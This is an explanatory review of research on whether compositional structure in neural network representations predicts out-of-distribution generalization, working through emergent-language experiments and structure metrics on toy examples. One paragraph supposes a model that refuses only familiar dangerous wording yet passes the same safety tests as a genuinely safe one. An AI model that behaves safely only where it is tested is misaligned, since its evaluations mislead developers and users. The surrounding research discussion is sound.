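# Does compositional internal structure predict out-of-distribution generalization?

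## What do compositional structure and out-of-distribution generalization mean?

Compositional generalization is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Someone who has seen blue triangles and red circles will recognise a blue circle at first sight. Artificial neural networks sometimes manage this and sometimes fail, and a high score on data like their training data does not show which will happen. Researchers have therefore looked for a better predictor inside the networks, and their main candidate is compositional structure. A network's internal code has this structure when parts of the code represent parts of the input and recombine freely. A structure score is any number meant to measure how compositional a code is. Several groups have compared such scores with success on unfamiliar inputs, and their results conflict. Some of the conflict is factual, but much of it comes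 from two loose terms. "Out-of-distribution" (OOD) covers at least five kinds of test, and "predicts" can mean four different claims.

### Codes with reusable parts

A neural network works in stages, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers, called a vector of activations, and passes it on. Any internal code that a network produces for an input is a representation of that input. Some experiments use strings of symbols instead of vectors, because people can inspect a string one symbol at a time. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues trained pairs of networks on a reconstruction game. A sender network receives an object with two to four attributes, such as colour and shape, and writes a short message. A receiver network gets only the message and must reconstruct the object. The symbols have no preset meaning,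 so the pair develops its own code, called an emergent language.

The idea of compositional structure comes from the study of human language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), the principle of compositionality is that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its parts determine the meaning of the whole. The principle also applies to other kinds of signs, such as road signs, where a red circle with a diagonal bar means roughly the same thing over a left-turn arrow as over a truck.

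Now take a world of two colours and two shapes, with blue circles held out of training, and two codes that a sender might develop for it:

| Object | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| blue triangle | BT | QX |
| red circle | RC | LM |
| red triangle | RT | MQ |
| blue circle (held out) | BC | ? |

Both codes work perfectly on the three training objects. Only in code A do those three messages determine the message for a blue circle, because the symbol B marks blue and C marks circle. Vectors can behave like code A. Under a property called linear factorization, every representation is the sum of one vector for the colour and one for the shape. The blue circle's vector then equals the vector for blue triangle plus red circle minus red triangle, all three of which the network has from training.

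Compositionality is harder to measure than the example suggests. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) point out in *Compositionality decomposed* that the principle is formally empty without further constraints. Code B also satisfies it if each object counts as a single part with its own meaning. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) add in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* that the everyday definition allows any function to combine the parts, and that it makes compositionality all-or-nothing even though human language is compositional only to a degree. Each structure score adds its own constraints, so two scores can rank the same codes differently.

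The question can also become circular. Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, takes successful generalization as the sign that an emergent language is compositional, and separately measures the language's regularity, which is how predictably the same meaning gets the same form. By that criterion, any network that generalizes has a compositional code, so structure predicts generalization by definition. The prediction can be tested only if researchers measure structure without using test accuracy, as Chaabouni and colleagues do. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, likewise separate compositional behaviour from compositional representation.

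### Five kinds of test

A test is in-distribution when its inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, and OOD when they don't. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of 449 papers, write the condition for a shift as p(x, y) in training ≠ p(x, y) in testing, where x is the input and y the right answer. Many different tests meet this condition, because p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x), so either the mix of inputs or the answers to them can change. Compositional tests normally change the inputs. For example, blue circles might be absent from training but appear in testing, while the right description of a blue circle stays the same.

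**Random held-out combinations.** Chaabouni and colleagues listed all possible objects, trained on a random 90% and tested on the rest. No test object had appeared in training, so success requires some kind of recombination. But in their setting with two attributes of 100 values each (say, colour and shape), each colour appears in training with about 90 of the 100 shapes. In *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, Auersperger and Pecina (2022) call such a test in-domain and argue that finding no correlation between compositionality and generalization on it is little evidence about what compositionality is good for.

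Papers disagree on whether randomly held-out combinations count as out-of-distribution (OOD). *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021) calls random splits in-distribution and reserves OOD for splits that systematically leave out values or combinations. *Emergent Communication for Rules Reasoning* (2023) uses "interpolated" OOD for held-out combinations of rules that each occurred in training. Both usages are reasonable. Once the split was made, a particular held-out blue circle could not appear in training, which supports calling it OOD. But it was selected without regard to colour or shape, so the test objects as a group resemble the training objects, which supports calling the split in-distribution.

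The choice of split has large effects. Auersperger and Pecina built a harder OOD test in which the value 0 occurred in only three training pairs, (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0), and the test set was all the remaining pairs containing a 0. The network design that Chaabouni and colleagues had used reached 91% accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs and about 0% on these. In *On (Emergent) Systematic Generalisation and Compositionality in Visual Referential Games* (2020), the choice of split changed the results markedly when the inputs were images but not when they were symbols.

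**Splits that maximise the difference in combinations.** Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, devised a way to make a test hard on purpose while keeping the parts alike. They call the primitive elements of an example atoms and the ways of putting them together compounds. If a network trains on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", a suitable test question is "Who produced Inception?", where the verb, the film and the question pattern are all familiar and only the combination is new. The method, maximum compound divergence (MCD), searches for a split with similar atom frequencies and very different compound frequencies. It measures both with one formula:

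divergence = 1 − Σ p^α · q^(1−α)

The sum runs over all elements, and p and q are an element's frequencies in training and in testing. For atoms, α is 0.5, which treats the two frequencies alike. For compounds, α is 0.1, so the result depends mostly on whether a compound occurs in training at all. A training frequency of 1% contributes a factor of 0.01^0.1, or about 0.63, while a frequency of zero contributes a factor of zero. Suppose training contains blue triangles and red circles in equal numbers, and the test contains blue circles and red triangles in equal numbers. The atom divergence is 0 because each colour and shape is equally common in both sets, and the compound divergence is 1 because no colour-shape pair occurs in both.

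On Keysers and colleagues' dataset of 239,357 questions, a random split had a compound divergence of 0.000. Its test questions are new, but the fragments inside them recur at the same rates as in training, so the split is in-distribution by this measure. The three MCD splits reached a compound divergence of about 0.7 with atom divergence held at 0.02. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) adopted the method with similar thresholds, atom divergence below 0.02 and compound divergence above 0.6.

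The method needs inputs with at least three parts. With two attributes, the only combination is the whole object, so every held-out object is a new combination, and even a random split makes the test set differ from the training set about as much as it can. Auersperger and Pecina made their two-attribute test harder by making a part rare. By the formula above, their split has an atom divergence of about 0.29, far over the 0.02 that Keysers and colleagues allow. A model may therefore fail the test as much because it learned a symbol poorly as because it cannot recombine symbols. Auersperger and Pecina concede that the border between in-domain and out-of-domain is not clear-cut, but reply that people cope with one or two examples. Moisio and colleagues criticize compound divergence because it is computed on inputs alone or outputs alone, never on the mapping between them. They add that their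 own results contradict the idea that it explains why some tests are hard.

**Unseen values.** Some tests leave a part out of training altogether. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* has an extrapolation split that excludes all factor values above a threshold from training, so a network might train on small and medium shapes and be tested on large ones. This is OOD by any definition, but it is not compositional generalization, which presupposes that each part occurred in training. A network might extrapolate an ordered attribute such as size from the values it has seen, but even a code with a perfect slot for colour has no symbol for violet if violet never appeared in training.

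**Longer or deeper structures.** Inputs can grow longer or deeper while the parts and the rules for joining them stay the same. Hupkes and colleagues (2019) call generalizing to such inputs productivity, and distinguish it from systematicity, the recombination of known parts (someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat"). Other tests put a familiar phrase structure in a new place. In COGS, a dataset that pairs English sentences with logical formulas, networks train on sentences like "Noah ate the cake on the plate", where the noun with an attached phrase is always the object. They are then tested on sentences like "The pizza in the oven burned", where it is the subject. Earlier studies found such structural cases much harder than using a known word in a new role. Moisio and colleagues attribute the gap to the low variety of structures in the training sets,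 and found that variety helped equally in both kinds of case.

Some out-of-distribution tests use inputs on which two rules disagree, even though both rules fit the training data. Suppose a network must pick out blue circles, and in training every circle is blue and every triangle is red. "Choose blue" and "choose circles" give identical answers until the network sees a red circle. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 networks to classify strings of brackets with a similar ambiguity. Each training string either was properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could succeed by checking the nesting or by counting. The test strings, such as "())(", had equal numbers of each bracket but were not properly nested. All the networks scored at least 99% on strings like those in training, but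 on the test strings some followed the nesting rule and others the counting rule. The training data don't determine which rule is right, so accuracy on the test strings depends on the researchers' decision to treat nesting as correct.

This last case is the closest to AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Safety training rewards good behaviour in the situations it includes, and evaluations confirm that behaviour in the situations somebody thought to try, but more than one rule could produce the same results. For example, a model that refuses dangerous requests and a model that refuses requests with familiar dangerous wording could pass the same tests and behave differently after release. Li and colleagues compare what is missing to the engineering tolerances of a well-understood instrument. If an internal measurement on familiar inputs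 could reliably distinguish such models, it would be evidence about their behaviour in untested cases.

### Four claims inside "predicts"

Read most literally, the question is whether, among runs of one setup, those with higher structure scores generalize better. To test this, researchers train the same design on the same data many times, changing only the random starting point. Chaabouni and colleagues did this in 141 settings and found a significant correlation in 4. The test requires runs that differ in how well they generalize. Conklin's smallest networks averaged 97.5% on random held-out meanings, with a confidence interval of half a point either way, so there was little variation for any score to explain. On an MCD split, the average fell to 72.9% and the interval widened to seven points, which is one reason Conklin added that test.

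Correlations across different models are easier to find but harder to interpret. The networks that Li and colleagues compared differed in depth, width and how strongly training penalised large weights, as well as in random seed. If two-layer networks tend to have a certain internal pattern and also tend to follow the nesting rule, the pattern will correlate with following the rule even if it gives no predictive information beyond the number of layers. Li and colleagues checked for this and found that the patterns did give additional information.

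If compositional structure is necessary for generalization, no network that scores low on structure generalizes well; if it is sufficient, no network that scores high generalizes badly. Either can be true even when the overall correlation is weak. Chaabouni and colleagues concluded that compositionality is not necessary for generalization but that its strictest form appears sufficient. Auersperger and Pecina, using a harder test and different networks, concluded that it is necessary but not sufficient. A high score would therefore predict good generalization if Chaabouni and colleagues are right, while a low score would predict poor generalization if Auersperger and Pecina are right.

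A necessity claim can also be a theorem. For models with a linear readout (the component that turns a representation into an answer), *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) sets conditions on what a model must be able to do and derives what its representations must look like. There is less support for sufficiency in work on disentanglement, the encoding of separate factors in separate parts or directions of a representation. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) reports that even a network given fully disentangled codes usually mixes the factors again in later layers and fails on new combinations. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still describes the relationship between disentanglement and generalization as unclear, and cites highly disentangled models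 that fail when factors interact.

Showing that a structure causes generalization, rather than only predicting it, requires an intervention. The usual one is ablation, which means removing or neutralizing a component and seeing what changes. Li and colleagues found attention patterns that predicted the nesting rule across their networks, but ablation showed that the components behind those patterns sometimes worked against the rule. Such a pattern can be useful for prediction, but it gives no reason to expect that training a network to have more of it would improve generalization.

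## How is compositional structure measured?

Researchers designed most structure scores for emergent languages, where they know the attributes of every object and can read every message. Some scores compare distances, some compare information, and others measure how well a set of parts can rebuild the code or the length of the shortest program that describes it. Two small codes are enough to show how these approaches differ.

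Suppose a sender describes a left lamp and a right lamp, each off (0) or on (1), with two symbols:

| Left lamp, right lamp | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| off, off | 00 | 00 |
| off, on | 01 | 01 |
| on, off | 10 | 11 |
| on, on | 11 | 10 |

Language A copies the states of the two lamps. Language B gives the state of the left lamp and then the exclusive-or (XOR) of both states, which is 1 if the lamps differ and 0 if they match. Language B loses no information. A receiver that gets 11 can work out that the left lamp is on and the right lamp is off, because the two differ. English allows both styles, as in "left on, right on" and "left on, right the same".

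### Distances

The most common score is topographic similarity (topsim), which Henry Brighton and Simon Kirby introduced in 2006. It measures whether similar objects get similar messages. *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025) gives the usual formula, which in words is:

topsim = Spearman correlation between (distance between messages i and j) and (distance between objects i and j), over all pairs i < j

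A Spearman correlation ranks each set of distances and correlates the ranks, so it runs from −1 to 1. The distance between two objects is usually the number of attributes on which they differ. The distance between two messages is usually the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The lamps give six pairs:

| Pair of objects | Distance between objects | Distance in Language A | Distance in Language B |
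|---|---|---|---|
| 00 and 01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 00 and 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 00 and 11 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 01 and 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 01 and 11 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 and 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The distances in Language A match the distances between objects exactly, so its topsim is 1. For Language B, both columns have four 1s and two 2s, with a mean of 4/3. The products of the paired deviations from the mean add up to −2/3, and the squared deviations in either column add up to 4/3. Dividing the first sum by the second gives a correlation of −0.5. Ranking the distances first would give the same result, because each column has only two distinct values. The score is negative because switching the left lamp alone changes both symbols, while switching both lamps changes only the first.

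The topsim of −0.5 depends heavily on how many brightness levels each lamp has. Suppose there are k levels, numbered from 0, and the second symbol is the remainder after dividing the sum of the two lamps' levels by k. With k = 2, this is the XOR code. Over all pairs of objects, topsim is (k − 3) / (2(k − 1)), which is −0.5 for two levels, 0 for three and 0.49 for a hundred. The rule is the same each time, so topsim values from input spaces of different sizes are not comparable.

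Even a perfect code can have a topsim well below 1. Conklin built a perfectly regular language for sentences with a subject, a verb and an object, and its topsim was 0.62. Chaabouni and colleagues show how this happens with a handmade language in which two symbols together encode the first attribute and one symbol encodes the second. A change in the first attribute can alter two symbols, which lowers topsim to 0.82 even though no symbol depends on both attributes. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) corrects for this by dividing each code's topsim by the topsim of a perfect code on the same objects.

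### Information

Several other scores come from information theory. Entropy measures how uncertain a quantity is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A lamp that is on half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, and a lamp that is always on has an entropy of 0. Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing Y reduces the uncertainty:

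I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

**Positional disentanglement (posdis)** is the degree to which each message position carries information about one attribute only. Chaabouni and colleagues adapted it from a disentanglement score for image models. For a message of length L with symbol sⱼ in position j:

posdis = (1/L) Σⱼ [I(sⱼ; a) − I(sⱼ; b)] / H(sⱼ)

Here a is the attribute that position j carries the most information about, and b is the attribute it carries the second most about. The calculation skips positions whose symbol never changes. In Language A, the first symbol carries 1 bit about the left lamp and none about the right, the second symbol does the reverse, and posdis is 1. In Language B, the first position also scores 1. The second position scores 0 because its symbol indicates whether the lamps match, which gives no information about either lamp alone, so posdis is 0.5. A receiver that has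 read the first symbol gets a full bit about the right lamp from the second, but posdis doesn't count this because it measures the information between one position and one attribute at a time.

Papers also use the name posdis for different formulas. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026) divides by the highest mutual information instead of the position's entropy, which removes the penalty for symbols that vary for unrelated reasons. Chaabouni and colleagues published the mutual informations for one of their languages. Its posdis is 0.70 by their formula and about 0.79 by the newer one.

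**Bag-of-symbols disentanglement (bosdis)** is for codes in which order is irrelevant, as in "cats and dogs" and "dogs and cats". It has the same form as posdis, but nⱼ, the number of times symbol j occurs in the message, replaces the symbol in position j, and the average runs over the V symbols of the vocabulary:

bosdis = (1/V) Σⱼ [I(nⱼ; a) − I(nⱼ; b)] / H(nⱼ)

Bosdis ranks the two lamp languages in the opposite order. In Language A, a message with one 1 could mean that either lamp is on, so the count of 1s carries half a bit about each lamp, and bosdis is 0. In Language B, a message contains exactly one 1 if and only if the right lamp is on, so the count carries 1 bit about the right lamp and half a bit about the left. The count's entropy is 1.5 bits, so bosdis is (1 − 0.5)/1.5, or 1/3. If Language A used separate symbols for the two lamps, such as L and l for the left and R and r for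 the right, its bosdis would rise from 0 to 1, even though it would still combine symbols in the same way.

**Residual entropy** allows a group of positions to encode one attribute together. Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*, needed this because their messages were binary and each of their six attributes had ten values. Ten values take 4 bits, so a compositional code needs 24 bits, although 20 are enough to give each of the million inputs a message of its own. With N attributes C₁ to C_N, and the message positions divided into one group for each attribute:

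residual entropy = minimum over groupings of (1/N) Σᵢ H(Cᵢ | symbols in group i) / H(Cᵢ)

A score of 0 means that each group of positions fully determines its attribute, and 1 means that the groups give no information about their attributes. Language A scores 0. Language B scores 0.5 because recovering the right lamp requires both positions, and assigning both to it leaves none for the left lamp. Searching over groupings can take a lot of computation, since there are 6²⁴ (about 5 billion billion) ways to assign 24 positions to six attributes. The computation needed for posdis grows only in proportion to message length.

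*Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space* (2026) uses a newer score that avoids the search by matching each bit of meaning to the one signal bit that best determines it. If two bits of meaning match the same signal bit, the worse match counts as a complete failure. Language A also scores 1 on this measure, and Language B 0.5.

Conklin and Kenny Smith devised four measures that separate the ways a code can depart from one-to-one encoding. All four are computed from a table of how often each symbol appears in each position for each value of an attribute. They range from 0 for a perfectly regular code to 1 for a maximally variable one. In the formulas, F(p) is the entropy of the symbol in position p given an attribute's value, averaged over that attribute's values.

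- **Synonymy** is high when many symbols can stand for one value. For each value it is the lowest H(symbol in position p | value) across positions, divided by log(number of symbols).
- **Homonymy** is high when one symbol can stand for many values. For each symbol it is the lowest H(value | symbol in position p) across positions, divided by log(number of values).
- **Word-order freedom** is high when an attribute has no fixed position. For each attribute it is the lowest F(p) across positions, divided by log(number of symbols).
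- **Entanglement** is high when two attributes share positions. For each pair of attributes it is 1 − max|F₁(p) − F₂(p)| / max(F₁(p), F₂(p)), with both maxima taken over positions.

The score for a whole language is an average over its values, symbols, attributes or pairs. Synonymy and word-order freedom are closely related, but they differ in a code that always marks red in the first position and blue in the second. Synonymy is 0 because each colour has one reliable symbol, but word-order freedom is above 0 because colour has no reliable position.

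Language A scores 0 on all four measures. Language B scores 0.5 on synonymy, homonymy and word-order freedom, because no single position reliably signals the state of the right lamp. But its entanglement is 0, the best possible value. The formula assigns the left lamp to the first position and the right lamp to none, so the two can't share a position.

### Rebuilding a code from its parts

All the scores above except topsim require discrete symbols, or vectors that someone has first cut into bins. Tree reconstruction error (TRE) works directly on both strings and vectors. Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, computes it in four steps:

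1. Describe every input as a tree of primitive parts, for example (blue, circle).
2. Choose a distance δ between representations and a rule, written *, for combining two of them. The rule might be addition.
3. Give each primitive a representation of its own and adjust all of these until the combinations come as close as possible to the network's actual representations.
4. Report the average distance that remains.

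In symbols, with f(x) for the network's representation of input x and η for the adjustable representations of the parts:

TRE = minimum over η of (1/n) Σ δ(f(x), η_a * η_b)

The sum runs over n inputs, each made of parts a and b. A TRE of zero means the parts and the rule reproduce the code exactly. If the representations are vectors and the rule is addition, a TRE of zero is the same as linear factorization.

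Andreas tested the score on vectors for English two-word phrases, using addition and cosine distance, which compares the directions of vectors. The error was low for phrases such as "application form" and "polo shirt" and high for phrases such as "lip service" and "nest egg". It correlated at −0.34 with human ratings of how compositional a phrase is, a modest relationship in the expected direction.

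For the lamps, each 0 is the vector (1, 0) and each 1 is (0, 1). Distance is the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates, so two different symbols are 2 apart. With addition as the rule, Language A has a TRE of 0. In Language B, a sum can reproduce the first symbol but not the second. Its best approximation of the second is (0.5, 0.5), which is off by 1 on every message, so the TRE is 1.

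Replacing addition with a different rule can reverse this result. If the rule keeps the first symbol and makes the second the XOR of the two parts' symbols, Language B has a TRE of 0 and Language A has a TRE of 1. Andreas proves that if the evaluator may pick any rule, the error can always be zero, provided that no two inputs have the same description, because the rule can list the right answer for every combination. A TRE is therefore meaningful only relative to a restricted rule that the evaluator fixed beforehand.

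Within that limit, the freedom to choose a rule is useful. *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* (Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi, 2020) used seven metrics to score nine handmade codes for 25 colours and 25 shapes. One code simply put a colour symbol next to a shape symbol. Two had no compositional structure. The other six combined their parts in more complicated ways, such as negation or dependence on context. Natural language often does this too. In "good cook", for example, "good" means good at cooking. Topsim, posdis and a version of bosdis gave most of the six complicated codes low scores. Only TRE with a learned linear rule gave all six high scores.

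TRE has a different weakness, which is that a sender that sends the same message for every object gets a perfect score, because identical parts can rebuild a constant code. Andreas found many low-error languages of this kind among trained networks. Some types of representation are also easier to decompose than others, whatever they encode. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) therefore divides the error for the real attributes by the error for randomly assigned ones. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) changes the third step instead. It takes a language model's own vectors for the two halves of a phrase and searches for a function that turns them into the model's vector for the whole phrase.

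Andreas also proved a link between TRE and topsim. If every reconstruction error is at most ε and the distance meets some mild conditions, two representations can be at most 2ε farther apart than their descriptions. So with a low TRE, similar objects can't have very different codes. But a low TRE does not guarantee a high topsim, because very different objects can still have the same code, as with the constant sender.

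### Description length

Elmoznino and colleagues base their definition of compositionality on Kolmogorov complexity, without a list of parts or a fixed rule. The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs x. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line loop prints them, while a million coin flips have high complexity because the program has to contain every flip.

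Let Z be a network's representations of many inputs. Elmoznino and colleagues assume that the shortest program for a compositional Z works in two stages. First it writes a short sequence of symbols, W, for each input, using a probability distribution p over sequences so that common ones cost few bits. Then a function f turns each sequence into a vector, and some extra bits correct the remaining errors. The total length is:

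K(Z) = K(p) + K(W|p) + K(f) + K(Z|W,f)

The compositionality of the representation is the ratio of this total to the cost of the second stage alone:

C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W) = K(Z) / [K(f) + K(Z|W,f)]

The ratio is high when Z as a whole takes a long program to describe but a simple function f can build it accurately from the symbols. A constant code scores low because K(Z) is small. An arbitrary code scores low because f has to be a lookup table with an entry for every possible sequence. With a vocabulary of 100 and two-symbol sequences, the table needs 10,000 entries. If each symbol has its own vector and f joins the vectors end to end, 100 entries are enough.

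A second version, Cᴸ(Z), takes the symbol sequences as given, so it can be applied to emergent languages. The messages are the sequences and the objects are Z. The two lamp languages score nearly the same on this measure because each can be decoded with a rule that fits on a line or two. With a hundred brightness levels there are 10,000 objects, so an arbitrary code would need a 10,000-line table. The rule for language A copies both symbols. The rule for language B copies the first symbol and subtracts it from the second, wrapping around to 99 below zero.

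This explains why topsim often works but can fail. Simple functions, such as copying or a linear map, tend to preserve distances, so Elmoznino and colleagues call topsim a reasonable heuristic. But a simple function can also scramble distances, as in Language B. They calculated C(Z) exactly for artificial representations whose generating program they knew, and it conflicted with topsim in several cases. C(Z) rose and topsim fell as representations of a fixed size were split into more parts, and the reverse happened as the vector for each word grew longer. Topsim was highest with a vocabulary of one word, which can't express anything.

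Elmoznino and colleagues compared emergent languages from ordinary training with those from iterated learning, in which networks are periodically reset and learn from the previous generation's language. Both Cᴸ and topsim were higher with iterated learning. The languages from ordinary training had a Cᴸ of about 1, the minimum, which means that their messages mapped to objects arbitrarily. Topsim has no comparable reference point for arbitrary mappings.

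No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so it has to be estimated. Elmoznino and colleagues estimated Cᴸ for emergent and natural languages, but left C(Z) for the representations of trained networks to future work. Their estimate of Cᴸ is also an awkward predictor of generalization because it is partly a generalization test itself. They train a network to decode messages, test it on the next unseen example, add that example to its training data and repeat. The summed prediction errors give the description length, so a language scores well if a new network soon decodes unseen messages correctly.

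### How much the scores disagree

The lamp languages differ in a single symbol rule, yet the gap between them, and even its direction, depends on the score:

| Score | Best value | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topsim | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Posdis | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bosdis | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Residual entropy | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| TRE with addition | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Synonymy, homonymy and word-order freedom (each) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
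| Entanglement | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same is true of emergent languages. Across all of Chaabouni and colleagues' runs in which the networks learned the game, the Spearman correlation was 0.08 between topsim and posdis, 0.31 between posdis and bosdis, and 0.38 between topsim and bosdis. Chaabouni and colleagues find it reassuring that all three are statistically significant, since all three scores are meant to capture compositionality. But the correlations are significant because there were so many runs. With a correlation of 0.08, a language's topsim rank is almost no help in predicting its posdis rank.

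Two more of their handmade languages both have a topsim of 0.75, so a study that reports only topsim could not distinguish them. One has a posdis of 0.79 and a bosdis of 0.13, because it relies on the order of the symbols. The other has a posdis of 0.43 and a bosdis of 1, because each of its symbols has one meaning wherever it appears.

Some scores also change with features of the experiment unrelated to structure. Chaabouni and colleagues argue that a good score should not depend much on how many different messages the channel allows, but topsim and bosdis both fell clearly as that number grew. Pooling runs with different channels could create or hide a correlation with generalization, so the researchers computed correlations separately within each setting.

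### Regularity and compositionality

Conklin argues that topsim, posdis and residual entropy measure regularity, not compositionality. In this view, compositionality is a yes-or-no property that a code has if it builds wholes out of parts somewhere, while regularity is a matter of degree and is the opposite of variation. A compositional code that is fully regular will score high on these measures, but one with variation may not.

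Natural languages have features that lower their scores on metrics such as topsim and posdis but don't stop speakers from understanding new sentences. English speakers can call the same animal a dog, a pup or a mutt, and they use "bank" for both a financial institution and the side of a river. Basque allows several word orders for "Ollie saw Ernest". Synonyms and free word order give similar meanings dissimilar messages, which reduces topsim. "Went" expresses an action and a tense in one piece, where a regular "goed" would keep them apart, so one position carries information about two attributes, which reduces posdis. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (2025) argues that the usual metrics don't directly measure this kind of fusion, or whether a code works by joining pieces end to end, and introduces separate measures for both.

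Chaabouni and colleagues accept that natural languages do more than place symbols with fixed meanings side by side, but argue that this simple notion of composition is adequate for these experiments because the objects are plain lists of attributes. This is reasonable if the aim is to recognise the code that a human engineer would write. The argument doesn't cover Language B, which describes a plain list of two attributes using a rule that can be stated in one sentence, yet receives only half the maximum score.

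Conklin's objection matters most for claims that compositionality is necessary for generalization. If a language with low posdis generalizes well, then generalization doesn't require this kind of regularity, but the network may still have composed something. The objection matters less for prediction, because regularity could be a useful predictor whether or not it amounts to compositionality. One practical response is to report several scores. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), for example, reports synonymy, homonymy and word-order freedom alongside topsim for the codes that people and large language models develop.

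### The parts and the distance

Every score researchers can currently compute for these codes requires a list of the true parts of the input, and a different list can reverse the result. Suppose the experimenter instead describes the lamps by whether the left one is on and whether the two differ. The four situations and the messages stay the same, but Language B's messages now copy the attributes. Language B therefore scores 1 on both topsim and posdis, while Language A scores −0.5 on topsim and 0.5 on posdis. Both lists are equally correct. The first seems natural because people think of lamps as separate objects, but a network may not divide its inputs the same way.

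The scores also depend on the choice of distance. Topsim needs one distance for objects and another for messages. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* adds up the numerical differences between property values, so sizes 1 and 5 are farther apart than sizes 1 and 2, while Chaabouni and colleagues count any two different values as equally far apart. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) points out that the evaluator chooses both the distance and the combination rule for TRE. The entropy-based scores have no explicit distance, but treating all differences between symbols as equal is also a choice. Cᴸ requires a choice of compression method instead of a distance.

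In a reconstruction game these choices are at least easy to state, because the experimenter built the objects from attributes. Other settings don't define the parts as clearly. *From Grunts to Lexicons* studies networks that search for food together, and treats the positions and scores of the items as the meanings. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* splits English phrases by their grammatical structure, and *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* uses labelled visual attributes. Andreas notes that without such a list of parts, the evaluator would have to discover the parts and measure the fit at the same time, a problem he leaves open.

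## Do more compositional emergent languages generalize better?

Two early studies trained many sender-receiver pairs and checked whether the pairs with more compositional languages did better on new objects. Andreas found that these pairs' performance dropped less between training and testing, but that they communicated worse overall. Chaabouni and colleagues found almost no correlation between compositionality and generalization, though most of their comparisons used ten runs or fewer, which weakens this null result. In the same paper, compositionality strongly predicted how well new receivers learned a language.

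### Andreas's first comparison

Andreas trained 100 sender-receiver pairs of recurrent networks, which read and write sequences one symbol at a time. The sender saw two objects with two attributes each, such as a red circle and a blue triangle, and the receiver had to reconstruct both from the message. A third of the possible object pairs never appeared in training. Andreas scored each language by tree reconstruction error (TRE), which is lower for more compositional languages.

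Languages with lower TRE had a smaller gap between training and test reward (r = 0.50). But they also earned less reward (r = 0.57), largely because many of them were useless, such as those that always used the same message. A pair that earns little reward in training can't drop much in testing, so a small gap can be a sign of failure. Both correlations persisted among pairs that earned more than half the maximum reward on held-out objects (0.6 for the gap and 0.38 for the reward), so useless languages don't fully explain them.

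Andreas also picked out two runs with very different languages but similar results. One language had a TRE of 2.96 and a test reward of 0.59, and the other had 4.30 and 0.61. He concluded that low TRE is "by no means a necessary condition" for good generalization. But in both runs the reward was about a fifth lower on the new objects than in training, so the example doesn't show that a language without structure can generalize almost perfectly.

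### The reconstruction game

Chaabouni and colleagues avoided the problem of useless languages by analysing only pairs with more than 99.9% accuracy on the training objects. These pairs all have nearly the same training accuracy, so a small gap between training and test accuracy is equivalent to high test accuracy.

In their reconstruction game, objects had 2 to 4 attributes with 4 to 100 values each, giving between 25 and 10,000 possible objects. Messages had a fixed length. Both networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), a type of recurrent network, with a memory of 500 numbers. The receiver learned by ordinary gradient descent. The sender couldn't, because choosing a symbol is an all-or-nothing step, so it learned by trial and error. It sampled symbols, and training made the choices that led to good reconstructions more likely. Training did not directly reward compositional messages.

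Each setting was a different combination of number of attributes, number of values, message length and vocabulary size. In each setting, the researchers normally trained ten pairs from different random starting points and held out a random 10% of the objects.

The size of the object space correlated strongly with test accuracy (Spearman 0.86), and languages that generalized appeared only in spaces of 625 objects or more. With two attributes of ten values each, test accuracy was zero, even for networks with a memory of only 100 numbers, which have less room to memorize. Whether a space was large because it had more attributes or more values made no significant difference. Chaabouni and colleagues therefore warn against concluding from small artificial worlds that ordinary networks can't generalize.

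A larger space also provides more training examples, so the researchers ran a control that held the number of examples fixed. They sampled 10,000 objects from spaces with 100, 140 and 200 values for each of two attributes. Test accuracy fell from 92.7% to 66.7% to 22.8% as the space grew. During training, each value of one attribute appeared with about 90 values of the other in the smallest space, but with only about 45 in the largest. The researchers attribute the drop in accuracy to this loss of variety.

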